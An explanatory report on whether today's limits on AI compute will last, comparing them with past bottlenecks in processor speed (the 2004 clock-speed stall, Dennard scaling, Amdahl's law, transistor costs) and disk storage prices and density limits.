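# Past computing bottlenecks and whether the limits on AI compute will last

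## What is a computing bottleneck, and when has it been overcome?

A computing bottleneck is the one input whose scarcity holds back a whole system at a given time. Processor speed, the cost of storage and network bandwidth (how much data a connection carries per second) have each been the bottleneck, and each later stopped being the main constraint. The scarce inputs now are specialised processors for artificial intelligence (AI chips), the memory that supplies them with data, and electricity. Leaders of most large AI companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can get, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI.

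People disagree about how long the shortage of AI compute will last. *From Scarcity To Abundance*, by the venture capital firm Madrona, argues from history that scarcity of this kind always ends, as it did for internet bandwidth after the 1990s. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI policy, stressed in a spring 2026 interview for Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* that software companies are used to growing ten or a hundred times over at short notice, but serving a hundred times more AI users would take new chip factories and gas turbines. The firms that make these hesitate to build for demand that may not appear. Heim still expects higher prices to resolve the shortage eventually. A stronger doubt is that physics, power supply or cost will stop the growth before supply catches up with demand.

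Forecasts of AI progress depend on whether the limits on compute will last. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks their "time horizon", the length of software task, in human working time, that a system completes with a given reliability. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) derives that this horizon grows in proportion to computing power, so that if the growth rate of computing halves, the growth rate of the horizon halves too. Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which computing growth slows from about 2028, the forecast date for AI completing month-long tasks at 50% reliability moves from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The result assumes that chips for experiments, rather than human or AI researchers, limit the discovery of better algorithms. If AI systems can work out how to use existing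 hardware much more efficiently, the delay shrinks.

Governments also have a stake, because they use access to chips as leverage. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that chips work well for this because large clusters are easy to detect and measure, sellers can refuse a buyer, and very few firms make them. Data and algorithms are much harder to withhold. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule against remote use of advanced chips in third countries, as Tao reported in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026). Chinese companies had been getting up to a quarter of their computing power that way, according to a Wall Street Journal passage in Political Wire's *New Rule Just Gave America the Edge Over China in AI* (2026).

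Such a lever weakens if chips become plentiful or if the same result needs fewer of them. Sastry and colleagues list hardware and algorithmic progress among the problems with their own proposal. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers two rival powers that agree to pause AI development. Their stocks of chips keep growing during the pause, so the later a country cheats, the less time it needs to catch up. In Gan's example, where computing power doubles every six months, a follower needs 12 months to catch a halted leader at the start of the pause and under six months two years later. Voluntary cooperation in this example holds only until month 18.9. The inputs are illustrative, but the direction of the effect follows from the growth in chips.

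### Why the slowest part sets the pace

Four parts of a computer system matter here. The processor does the arithmetic. Working memory, mostly chips of a type called DRAM, holds the numbers the processor currently needs. Storage, on disks or flash chips, keeps data when the power is off but takes far longer to read than working memory. The network carries data between machines.

A processor sits idle while it waits for data from memory. Constantin wrote in *The Transistor Cliff* (2023) that even the most efficient AI models of the time spent 40% of their training time on calls to memory. At that rate, a ten-day training run would consist of six days of arithmetic and four of waiting. A processor twice as fast would cut the arithmetic to three days, but the whole run only to seven. Even an infinitely fast processor would leave the four days of waiting, a limit engineers call Amdahl's law.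 Well before processors became that fast, spending more on them would shorten the run very little, and memory would be the bottleneck.

A part can become the bottleneck even as it improves, if other parts improve faster. In the two decades before Constantin wrote, DRAM bandwidth rose 30-fold while processor speed rose 90,000-fold.

Production works in a similar way. An AI chip needs a logic die (the part that calculates), stacks of fast memory and a packaging step that joins them, and Epoch AI found that these inputs are not equally scarce. A factory with logic dies for a million chips but memory for half a million can finish only half a million. A Stanford course page describes the whole industry as a chain of chips, memory bandwidth, energy and network links that grows only as fast as its weakest link. That is slightly too strict, because programmers can sometimes ease a memory bottleneck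 by rewriting software to use memory less often.

### Compute and the H100-equivalent

Compute is the amount of calculation available or used. Engineers quote it as a rate, in operations per second, when they describe a chip, and as a total when they describe what went into training a model. Constantin gives the link between the two:

total compute = training time × number of processors × peak speed × utilisation

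Utilisation is the share of time that processors spend calculating. It tends to fall as a company adds processors, because they spend longer sending data to one another. If a company doubles its processors and utilisation drops from 60% to 45%, it gets only 1.5 times the compute.

Adding up chips of different makes requires a common unit. In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI uses the H100-equivalent, named after the Nvidia H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the figure for an H100, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. 8-bit numbers are short, low-precision numbers that suit AI. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

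For a sense of scale, the largest AI data centre in August 2024 had about 80,000 H100-equivalents, by Epoch AI's count. The largest known site in November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The world total had passed 15 million by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

H100-equivalents are based on chips' on-paper specifications and leave out memory and the links between chips, which can matter more than arithmetic, as the ten-day training run shows. Epoch AI's *AI chips* presents an index that includes both. By that index, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A count of H100-equivalents can therefore understate a gain in useful capacity, or overstate one where memory lags.

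### High price, shortage, durable limit

Writers on AI hardware use the word "limit" for conditions that call for different remedies. The mildest is a high unit price, which can rise even as computation gets much cheaper. Nvidia's flagship AI chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, but the later chip, the H100, did seventeen times as much computation per dollar, by Epoch AI's figures.

A shortage occurs when buyers want more than suppliers can deliver at the current price. In a textbook market, the price then rises until enough buyers drop out, but real sellers often ration instead. In March 2026, heavy users of Anthropic's Claude models reached a five-hour usage limit in 20 minutes. Heim told Scientific American that AI companies currently prefer such limits to higher prices, so that every customer gets something. Companies also ration compute internally. OpenAI shut down its video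 generator Sora to free compute for other work, according to Semafor's *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*. In an extreme shortage, paying more hardly helps. The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, warned that in 2027 "even money can't buy goods", as Herbst reported in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (2026).

A durable limit is a constraint that money and a few years of building do not remove, because physics, law, land or the size of the economy sets it. Physics, for example, has kept the clock speed of processors, the number of steps a chip takes per second, flat since 2004. Law is a softer limit because governments can change it and people can evade it. The US government tightened its chip export controls on China in 2023 and again in April 2025, then partly loosened them later that year. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought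 between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025.

These conditions can be told apart by what happens when a buyer offers twice the going price. If the only problem is a high price, the buyer could already have bought the goods without offering more. In a shortage, the buyer gets the goods but someone else usually goes without, and the total supply grows once new factories open. Under a durable limit, the total supply does not grow even when there is time to build new factories.

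Some cases are harder to classify. The chairman of Adata, another memory company, predicted that the DRAM shortage could last ten more years despite new factories, as Udinmwen reported in *Adata boss predicts memory shortages and soaring DRAM prices will persist* (2026). Adata benefits from this belief because it sells memory. Even if the forecast is right, this would still be a shortage, because more factories would relieve it and a slump in demand would end it within months.

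### How a bottleneck ends

There are four ways out.

1. The unit gets cheaper, until the same budget buys enough. Storage is the familiar case.
2. Buyers spend more. When the online services of the 1990s ran short of dial-up capacity, network companies raised hundreds of millions of dollars and built it, as Parekh, in *AI*, recalls from financing them at Goldman Sachs.
3. Designers find another route to the same result. Clock speeds never recovered, but chips with more processing cores did more work at the same speed. Software offers routes as well, and it is one reason why the price of a given score on AI benchmarks fell five- to tenfold a year in the data of Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*.
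4. Demand grows less than people feared, or than builders hoped, and the capacity they built for it is left over. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, raises this risk for today's memory makers.

Most real cases combine these ways out, and the mix affects how long a trend can continue. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown about 3.5-fold a year. The amount of compute each dollar buys has therefore grown about 1.4-fold a year, so most of the growth has come from spending, the second way out. Spending cannot outgrow the economy indefinitely. The size of the economy does not limit how far the price of computation can fall, although physics may.

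### From growth rates to doubling times

Some sources give growth as a yearly factor and others as a doubling time, and comparing them takes one formula. If a quantity multiplies by g every year, then after t years it has multiplied by g to the power t. It has doubled when that power equals 2, and solving for t gives

doubling time in years = ln 2 / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm and ln 2 is about 0.693. For g = 1.41, ln g is 0.344, and 0.693 / 0.344 is two years. That is the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. For g = 1.49, ln g is 0.399 and the doubling time is 1.7 years. This second figure is the recent pace of performance per dollar, meaning the computing speed that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys, for the AI chips in Epoch AI's sales data.

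| Quantity | Yearly factor | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM bandwidth, two decades to 2023 | 1.19 | 4 years | Constantin |
| Transistors on a chip (Moore's law) | 1.41 | 2 years | Epoch AI |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49 | 1.7 years | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 | 9 months | Epoch AI |
| Compute for training frontier language models, since 2020 | 5 | 5.2 months | Epoch AI |

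The rise in the first row is 30-fold over 20 years, so g is the twentieth root of 30, or about 1.19. Small differences in g compound, so over ten years a g of 1.41 gives a 31-fold rise and a g of 1.49 gives a 54-fold rise.

A single growth factor can also hide uncertainty and uneven progress. Epoch AI gives an uncertainty range of 1.36 to 1.66 around the 1.49 figure, which means a doubling time between 1.4 and 2.3 years. The gains also came in a burst. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, a rate that takes twelve years to double. Then buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and it roughly doubled in a year. An analyst who fitted a curve in the summer of 2024 would have concluded that progress had nearly stopped.

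Projecting a bottleneck forward carries the same danger. In one scenario in Constantin's 2023 essay, DRAM bandwidth keeps improving slowly, and the compute used in the largest training runs only triples by 2030. At the fivefold yearly growth in the table, compute triples in about eight months. Constantin listed possible ways around the memory problem, including stacked memory and software that accesses memory less often, but assumed in this scenario that nobody would find one in time.

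## What happened when processors stopped getting faster?

A processor's speed on a single task depends on its clock speed (steps per second) and on how many instructions (elementary operations such as an addition) it completes per step. From the mid-1980s to the early 2000s, engineers improved both, and the speed of an ordinary program doubled about every 20 months without anyone rewriting it. When clock speed stopped rising around 2004, engineers worked around the limit by using many processors at once. This helps only with work that can be split into independent parts.

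### The fast decades

*A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* (Hennessy and Patterson, 2019) charts how fast single processors ran standard test programs from about 1980 onwards. Growth in speed went through five phases.

| Phase | Growth per year | Doubling time | Gain over ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until the mid-1980s | 22% | 3.5 years | 7-fold |
| 1986 to about 2002 | 52% | 1.7 years | 66-fold |
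| After that, as chips gained several cores | 23% | 3.3 years | 8-fold |
| Later, as extra cores helped less | 12% | 6 years | 3-fold |
| The last years before the lecture | 3% | 23 years | 1.3-fold |

The last two columns follow from the growth rates. For the earliest phase, the chart's label gives a doubling time of 2.5 years, which would require growth of 32% a year. That doesn't match the growth rate on the same label, so one of the two figures must be wrong. The lecture text supports the main contrast, giving growth of about 50% a year between 1986 and 2002 and "only a few percent" at the end.

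The jump to 52% began with simpler instruction sets, the vocabularies through which software controls a processor. The time a program takes is the product of three numbers:

time = instructions × clock cycles per instruction × time per cycle

Engineers at the computer maker DEC compared older, complex instruction sets with simpler ones. A program for a complex design needed 75% as many instructions, but each instruction took five to six times as many cycles. Since 0.75 × 5.5 is about 4, the simple design ran programs about four times as fast.

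Most of the later gains came from higher clock speeds. According to *The Future of Microprocessors*, a 2011 article that relies heavily on Intel data, Intel's processors became 1,000 times faster over two decades, with faster transistors alone accounting for a factor of almost 100 and better designs for the remaining factor of about ten.

### The stall of 2004

In early 2002, few people expected processors to stop getting faster. *The Increase In Chip Speed Is Accelerating, Not Slowing* (Markoff, 2002) reported that Intel had run part of a processor at 10 gigahertz (GHz, billions of steps per second) in its laboratory. Intel's fastest product at the time ran at 2.2 GHz, and such laboratory results usually came several years before products.

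In *The Free Lunch Is Over*, an essay for programmers, Sutter (2004) pointed out that on the old trend, 10 GHz processors should have been on sale by early 2005. Intel had reached only 3.4 GHz, and in autumn 2004 it abandoned its plans for a 4 GHz chip.

Intel had already changed course in May 2004, when it cancelled Tejas, its next single-core Pentium 4, and a related server chip called Jayhawk, as the trade magazine eWeek reported. According to R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors*, Intel also brought its dual-core chips forward by 12 to 18 months. These chips put two complete processors on one piece of silicon.

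Intel's spokesman denied that engineering difficulties led it to cancel the two chips and said that dual-core chips made more business sense. IT World Canada, which printed the denial, also cited reports that both cancelled chips used even more power than the Pentium 4 of the day, which already ran hot. Heat is the better explanation. According to The Kurzweil Library's *Intel’s Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall*, Intel acknowledged that it had hit a "thermal wall", and an IBM chief technologist said that "classical scaling is dead". Intel's competitors were also turning to multicore chips, which a purely commercial decision at Intel would not explain.

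### Why power per unit area stayed constant, then rose

A transistor is a switch. Each time it flips, the chip has to charge or discharge the wiring attached to it. The energy this takes is proportional to the wiring's capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt) and to the square of the voltage. Multiplying by the number of flips per second gives the power:

power = capacitance × voltage² × frequency

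In 1974 Robert Dennard of IBM and his colleagues worked out what happens to this product when engineers shrink a transistor and lower its voltage in the same proportion. A typical new generation of chips multiplied every length by 0.7, with these results:

1. The area of a transistor falls to 0.7 × 0.7, or about half, so twice as many fit on the same chip.
2. Capacitance falls to 0.7, because the wires are shorter.
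3. Voltage falls to 0.7, so voltage squared falls to 0.49.
4. Each transistor switches in 0.7 of the time, so frequency can rise to 1.4.

Each transistor therefore uses 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4 = 0.48 times as much power as before. Twice as many transistors, each using half the power, give off the same heat per square millimetre. Under this pattern, called Dennard scaling, the chip does 2.8 times as much (twice the transistors, 1.4 times as fast) for the same electricity.

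If the voltage cannot fall, each transistor uses 0.7 × 1 × 1.4 times its previous power, which is about the same as before. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so the heat per square millimetre doubles. A 100-watt chip would draw 200 watts after one generation and 3,200 after five. The US National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) estimates that air cooling can handle about 130 watts.

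Keeping the frequency constant helps, but not enough, because power still rises 1.4-fold (0.7 × 2) per generation. Keckler (2011), in a keynote for the graphics-chip designer Nvidia, calculated that the capability of a chip with a fixed power budget grows 1.4-fold per generation instead of 2.8-fold, and that after a decade it is 32 times lower than it would have been under Dennard scaling.

Voltage stopped falling because transistors leak. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its control terminal passes a threshold. Below the threshold, an energy barrier holds back most electrons, but heat gives a few enough energy to cross it. Every 100-millivolt cut in the threshold raises this leakage about tenfold, according to the National Research Council. Leakage hardly mattered at the 800-millivolt thresholds of older chips, but it would be 10,000 times greater at 400 millivolts. Engineers could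 lower the supply voltage without lowering the threshold, but the chip would slow down because a transistor's speed depends on the gap between the two.

Better manufacturing could not remove the problem because the spread of electron energies depends on temperature and does not shrink with the transistor. Refrigerating the chip reduces leakage, but it is usually not worthwhile for small and medium-sized machines.

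The industry had overcome a heat problem once before. Until the mid-1980s, most chips used circuits that drew power all the time. Designers then moved to CMOS circuits, which draw little power except when a value changes. This switch cut the power needed for a computation more than 30-fold. No comparable replacement was ready in 2004. The National Research Council considered transistors made of nanotubes and graphene, but these also control current with an energy barrier and would face a similar voltage limit.

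Designers had also brought the limit closer by raising clock speeds faster than transistors improved. If both were built with the same manufacturing technology, a Pentium 4 would run about six times as fast as Intel's older 486 but use 23 times the power.

### Several cores and Amdahl's law

Designers could get round the limit by using several slower processors instead of one fast one. On those figures, 23 processors of the older type would use as much power as one Pentium 4 and together do almost four times as much work. Extra transistors also add more performance when they are spread over several cores. According to Pollack's rule, an industry rule of thumb, doubling the transistors in a single core makes it only about 40% faster, while using the same transistors for a second core can double the output.

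It can, if the work divides. Amdahl's law, which limited the gain from a faster processor in the ten-day training run, limits the gain from extra processors in the same way. Let p be the share of a job that cores can do in parallel and n the number of cores. Then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / n)

If a job takes ten hours on one core and nine hours of that work can run in parallel, 16 cores cut the nine hours to 34 minutes. The remaining hour can't be split, so the whole job takes 1 hour 34 minutes, which is 6.4 times faster. Even with unlimited cores the job would still take an hour, so it can never run more than 10 times faster.

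| Share of the work that runs in parallel | 4 cores | 16 cores | 64 cores | Unlimited cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 3.1 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 99% | 3.9 | 13.9 | 39 | 100 |

Even when 99% of a program can run in parallel, 64 cores make it far less than 64 times faster. Hennessy and Patterson put the speed-up at about 35 times, slightly below the 39 that Amdahl's law gives. If idle cores keep drawing power, more than a third of the energy is wasted.

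Adding cores also did not solve the heat problem. Because voltage had stopped falling, a chip with twice as many cores drew far more power, so designers had to slow some cores down or switch them off. Engineers call this dark silicon. Keckler estimated that the number of conventional cores could grow by at most 40% per generation.

### Graphics chips and neural networks

An ordinary core uses much of its energy selecting which instructions to run next. To keep busy, it predicts which way a program will branch and starts running the instructions on that branch. Hennessy and Patterson report that wrong predictions wasted an average of 19% of the instructions on an Intel Core i7.

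Computer graphics needs few control circuits, because a graphics chip applies the same instructions to huge numbers of pixels, most of which do not depend on one another. One instruction can therefore drive many arithmetic units in lockstep, and the designer can fill the chip with those units.

Engineers had long known that specialised hardware saves energy. *The Future of Microprocessors* reports 50- to 500-fold gains in energy efficiency for some tasks. But programmers had little reason to write for a specialised chip when the next ordinary processor was likely to overtake it. Writing for specialised chips became worthwhile once ordinary processors stopped getting faster.

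Neural networks, the basis of modern AI, suit parallel hardware unusually well because most of their computation is multiplying matrices, which are large grids of numbers. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices produces a million results, each the sum of 1,000 products. No result depends on another, so a million arithmetic units could in principle work on them at once. Each input number is used in 1,000 multiplications, so a chip that stores it near the arithmetic units spends less time waiting for memory. The order of operations is also known in advance, so the chip doesn't have to guess which comes next.

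Hennessy and Patterson give an example of how much this kind of work gains from parallel hardware. Researchers sped up a matrix multiplication about 63,000-fold over a simple Python version. Some of the gain came from a faster language and better use of memory. Parallel hardware contributed a factor of roughly 70, through the use of many cores and instructions that handle 16 numbers at once.

Neural networks also tolerate imprecise numbers. General-purpose processors usually handle numbers of 32 or 64 bits, but a trained network often runs well on 8 bits or fewer, and shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less data traffic. The first TPU, a chip Google has used since 2015 to run trained networks, exploits all of this. Its grid of 256 by 256 multipliers performs 65,536 multiplications per clock cycle, about 100 times as many as a general-purpose core can. On six common Google workloads,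 it was on average 29 times as fast as a general-purpose processor and used less than half the power.

Some steps still have to happen in order. The layers of a network run one after another, and chips must stop to exchange results. If these steps make up just 0.01% of a job, Amdahl's law limits 10,000 processors to a 5,000-fold speed-up, so half the hardware is effectively idle.

### Are transistors still getting denser and cheaper?

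Extra cores and graphics chips both turn more transistors into more computation, so both depend on Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of transistors on a given area of chip would double every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. According to Hennessy and Patterson, progress began to fall behind that schedule around 2000, and by 2018 the gap was about 15-fold. That gap equals almost four doublings, or nearly eight years of progress at the predicted rate.

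Moore's argument was also about money, because denser chips were supposed to make each transistor cheaper. Whether they do depends on how fast the price of a wafer, the silicon disc on which a factory makes chips, rises compared with density:

cost per transistor = wafer price / (wafer area × transistors per unit area)

Live in the Future's *TSMC's 2nm Wafers Cost $30,000 Each* applies this to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips. TSMC does not publish its wafer prices, so the figures are estimates from analysts and press reports. Names such as "2nm" (2 nanometres) are labels for generations of the manufacturing process.

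| Process and year | Wafer price | Million transistors per mm² | Cost per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm, 2011 | $3,000 | 15.3 | $2.77 |
| 7 nm, 2018 | $10,000 | 91.2 | $1.55 |
| 5 nm, 2020 | $16,000 | 171.3 | $1.32 |
| 3 nm, 2022 | $20,000 | 291.8 | $0.97 |
| 2 nm, 2025 | $30,000 | 358.5 | $1.18 |

Transistor density rose only 23% between 2022 and 2025, a pace at which it would take ten years to double. The price of a wafer rose 50% over the same period, so each transistor became 22% more expensive.

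The dispute is mainly about when costs stopped falling. Constantin, using figures from the consultancy International Business Strategies, dates this to the 28 nm generation of 2011. Milind Shah, an engineer at Google, also found that costs had been flat since then. By the estimates in the table, however, the cost fell another 65% between 2011 and 2022.

Much of the difference probably comes from what each estimate includes. The table uses the highest density TSMC quotes and assumes that every transistor on the wafer ends up in a working chip. Real designs are less dense, and large AI chips lose more of the wafer to defects. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026), a market analyst's model of such large chips, gives much higher figures of about $5.40 per billion transistors at 5 nm, rising to around $11 at TSMC's coming 1.6 nm process. Bajarin is more confident in the upward trend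 than in the exact figures.

The recent estimates agree that the cost per transistor is rising, at least for the newest processes. Hutcheson, who championed Moore's law for more than 40 years, reaches the same conclusion in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* (2025), because the cost per unit of wafer area now rises faster than density. The rise may continue with the next process. TSMC is reportedly considering a price of up to $45,000 for a 1.6 nm wafer, according to HWCooling's *TSMC’s 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive*. At that price, density would have to rise by 50% to keep the cost per transistor level.

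Part of the increase may be temporary. TSMC cannot meet demand, and its gross margin reached a record 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026, so more supply or competition could bring wafer prices down. But factories have become more expensive. Bajarin estimates capacity for 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion at 5 nm and costs $28 to $30 billion at 2 nm. A more expensive transistor can still be worth buying if it does more or uses less power, and the performance per dollar of AI chips has kept rising, according to Epoch AI.

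### How the warnings of 2004 and 2011 turned out

The limit on clock speed is still in place. By the end of Hennessy and Patterson's chart, programs that have to take their steps in order were getting about 3% faster a year, however many cores the machine had. Computing got around the limit because its most valuable new use happened to consist of work that can be split up, and because the computer graphics market had already paid for suitable chips. The history of processor speed therefore shows that a limit can stop mattering for a particular kind of work without going away. Whether that happens depends on the work as much as on the hardware.

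Sutter told programmers at the end of 2004 that they could no longer wait for faster chips to speed up their software. Programs would have to do several things at once to benefit from new processors. That prediction has held up well. He also expected programming languages to support parallel work better, and they did. The C++ standard at the time did not mention threads (streams of instructions that run side by side), but the 2011 standard added them.

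Sutter was less accurate in expecting the processor to hold software back more, and networks, databases and other input and output to hold it back less. By 2011 the National Research Council was reporting that memory, disks and networks were the main bottlenecks in web search. He was right to stress how slow main memory is compared with the processor, a gap that later held back AI as well. But he did not predict in the essay how much of the work would move to graphics chips. He discussed combining different kinds of processor in a sequel, *Welcome to the Jungle*.

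The National Research Council warned in 2011 that it would be "game over" for growth in computing performance unless parallel programming became widespread. It noted that programmers could use two or four cores well by giving each a separate task, but had mostly not learned to split a single task across cores. This remains hard for software in general, but growth continued because AI needed parallel versions of only a few standard operations, such as matrix multiplication, which specialists could write once for everyone else to use.

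The council correctly forecast that ordinary processors would improve more slowly, but its estimate was too low for the first years. It expected single-processor performance, measured by clock speed, to double only once per decade after 2004. On the test programs in Hennessy and Patterson's chart, performance at first grew 23% a year, enough for an eightfold gain per decade, because designers still found ways to do more per clock cycle. Growth then fell to 3% a year, below the council's forecast.

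The council's forecast for density was more accurate. It doubted that density could keep growing at the pace of the time for more than another 10 to 15 years, or until sometime between 2021 and 2026. The move to 2 nm in 2025 brought a small gain in density.

The council also worried about the cost of specialised chips. A typical design cost $20 to $50 million, too much for all but the largest markets. Live in the Future cites International Business Strategies estimates that put a 5 nm design at about $540 million. The AI market has become large enough to cover that cost.

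## How did storage become cheap, and did the fall last?

The price of a gigabyte of disk storage fell by a factor of more than 600 million between 1956 and 2022. Most of the fall came from manufacturers packing more data onto each square inch of disk, eventually reaching densities that physicists had expected heat to make impossible. But the price has fallen much more slowly since about 2010, and in 2026 it rose.

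### Prices since 1956

IBM's first disk drive, the 350 of 1956, was as big as two large refrigerators and held 3.75 megabytes. According to StorageNewsletter, a trade publication, it sold for $34,500, which works out to $9.2 million per gigabyte. That price is consistent with the drive's monthly rent of $650, because it is about 53 times the rent, the same ratio as for a later version of the drive.

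In the table below, the prices for 1981 to 2010 come from *Hard Drive Prices Over Time* (2011). The last price comes from *Hard Drive Cost Per Gigabyte*, in which Backblaze, an online backup company that buys disks in bulk, reports what it paid.

| Year | Dollars per gigabyte | Average fall per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 9,200,000 | |
| 1981 | 300,000 | 13% |
| 1990 | 10,000 | 31% |
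| 2000 | 10 | 50% |
| 2010 | 0.10 | 37% |
| 2022 | 0.014 | 15% |

These prices are in dollars of the day, and the first would be nearly $100 million in 2022 dollars. The early figures are also rough. Backblaze's *Farming Hard Drives* puts the 1981 price above $1 million, more than three times the figure in the table. John McCallum, who compiled the best-known series, recorded the lowest prices he could find. Our World in Data's *Historical price of disk drives* (2024) adjusts them for inflation.

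The sources agree better on the pace. AI Impacts' *Costs of information storage* (2015) finds that the price fell tenfold every 4.6 years between 1985 and 2015, close to the table's 4.5 years for 1981 to 2010. It reports the same pace back to 1955, but that longer series mixes several kinds of storage. The price of disks alone fell tenfold about every seven years over the whole period, because it fell more slowly in the early decades.

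Storing a 4-megabyte compressed song cost $40 in 1990 and 4 cents in 2000, which is why pocket music players with thousands of songs became practical. Backblaze could sell unlimited backup for $5 a month. At its 2009 disk prices, a year's subscription of $60 paid for about 530 gigabytes, compared with 6 megabytes at the 1990 price.

### How engineers fitted more on a disk

A disk drive stores data on spinning platters with a thin magnetic coating. A head on a movable arm magnetises tiny regions of the coating in one direction or the other, and later senses those directions to read the data back. The capacity is

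capacity = bits per square inch × area of each surface × number of surfaces

The first drive stored 2,000 bits per square inch, and drives in 2023 stored about 1.4 trillion, a 700-million-fold increase. Capacity rose only about ten-million-fold, to 36 terabytes (36,000 gigabytes) in 2025, because the total recording surface in a drive shrank about 70-fold. Higher density produced the entire gain in capacity and also let manufacturers make drives far smaller and cheaper.

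Heads had to fly closer to the disk for bits to shrink, because the magnetic field of a small region fades within a short distance. IBM's heads flew about 6 micrometres above the surface in 1962, and modern heads fly over a hundred times closer, at tens of nanometres or less. Finer magnetic coatings gave the bits sharper edges. Error-correcting codes added extra bits that a drive could use to reconstruct misread data, so designers could accept a noisier signal.

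Adding platters to each drive helped mainly in recent years. A typical 3-terabyte desktop drive in 2013 had four platters, and by late 2024 some drives had 11. Manufacturers made room for them partly by filling drives with helium, which causes less turbulence than air. According to *CW@50*, a history of data storage, helium raised capacity by 50% when it was introduced in 2014.

Disk speed improved much less than capacity. The first drive took about 600 milliseconds to reach a piece of data and modern drives take 2.5 to 10, because an arm still has to move and a platter has to turn. This gave an advantage to flash memory, which stores data as electric charge in chips and has no moving parts. Flash density nearly doubled every year from 2000 to 2010, according to *Prices for Data Storage Equipment and the State of IT Innovation* by Byrne (2015), a Federal Reserve economist. When that growth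 slowed, manufacturers stacked memory cells in layers. Flash became the standard storage in phones and most laptops, but around 2019 it still cost four to nine times as much per bit as disk, so data centres kept most of their data on disks.

### The density limit of 1997

The coating on a disk consists of magnetic grains, and each bit covers a group of them. Heat can flip the magnetisation of a grain at random. The standard model for how long this takes on average is

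time to flip = t₀ × exp(K × V / kT)

where V is the volume of the grain, K is the energy per unit volume that holds its magnetisation in place, and kT is the energy of heat at temperature T. The constant t₀ is about a billionth of a second.

The average time a grain keeps its direction grows exponentially with the ratio KV/kT, so small changes in grain size change it greatly. At a ratio of 55, that time is 24 million years. Halving the grain's volume cuts the ratio to 27.5 and the time to about 15 minutes.

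In experiments, Weller and Doerner saw recorded signals begin to decay at a ratio of about 35, which corresponds to 18 days in the formula. Semiconductor Digest gives 55 as the minimum for data to last more than five years in a drive. Drives need this margin because grains vary in size. In a coating with an average ratio of 55, a grain 30% smaller than average lasts less than two years.

Engineers could not keep the grains large as bits shrank, because each bit needs many grains. With too few, its edges become ragged and the head misreads it. They also could not freely choose a material with a higher K, because it takes a stronger field to magnetise, and the field a write head can produce is limited.

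Charap, Lu and He (1997), in *Thermal stability of recorded information at high densities*, simulated the density at which these requirements conflict. They modelled the motion of the magnetisation, with random flips from heat, for bits that lie flat along the disk's surface, as they did on all disks at the time. They assumed heads of the strength then available. Weller and Doerner report that the resulting limit was about 40 gigabits (billion bits) per square inch. Other predictions ranged from 36 to 100.

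Commodity hard drives stored about 110 gigabits per square inch in 2005, about 500 in 2013 and 1,400 in 2023, which is 35 times the limit predicted in 1997.

One way around this limit was a coating with two magnetic layers, separated by a film of ruthenium three atoms thick. The layers are magnetized in opposite directions, so their fields partly cancel. This gives the coating the sharp signal of a thin film, while its grains keep more of the volume that protects them from heat. In measurements shown in Semiconductor Digest, such coatings lost much less signal than ordinary ones of comparable magnetic thickness.

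A larger gain came from perpendicular recording, which stands the bits upright. Shun-ichi Iwasaki, a professor in Japan, showed its advantages in 1976, but Toshiba sold the first such drive only in 2005. A soft magnetic layer under the coating draws the head's field straight down through the grains. This strengthens the field, so it can write to a material with a higher K. The grains can also be tall and narrow, so they take up less surface without losing as much volume. *CW@50* credits the method with up to a tenfold increase in capacity.

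Designers also learned to use fewer grains per bit. Weller and Doerner describe bits made of several hundred grains, while a bit on a 2013 drive had about 18.

The physics in the 1997 calculation was sound, and heat still flips small grains as the formula predicts. But the simulation held fixed the direction of the bits, the structure of the coating and the field available for writing, and engineers later changed all three. Treating such a result as a limit on disks in general means assuming that nobody will change the design.

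Engineers' judgements of their technology's limits had been unreliable before. In *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve* (1992), the Harvard business scholar Clayton Christensen studied how disk makers decided that a component had matured. An S-curve describes a technology that improves slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limit. Christensen found that progress levelled off at different points for different firms. Some switched to thin-film heads while others kept improving the older ferrite heads to much higher densities. Those that switched early gained no clear advantage. Christensen also suggested that a forecast of maturity can cause the slowdown it predicts, because a firm that believes the forecast stops investing in the old component.

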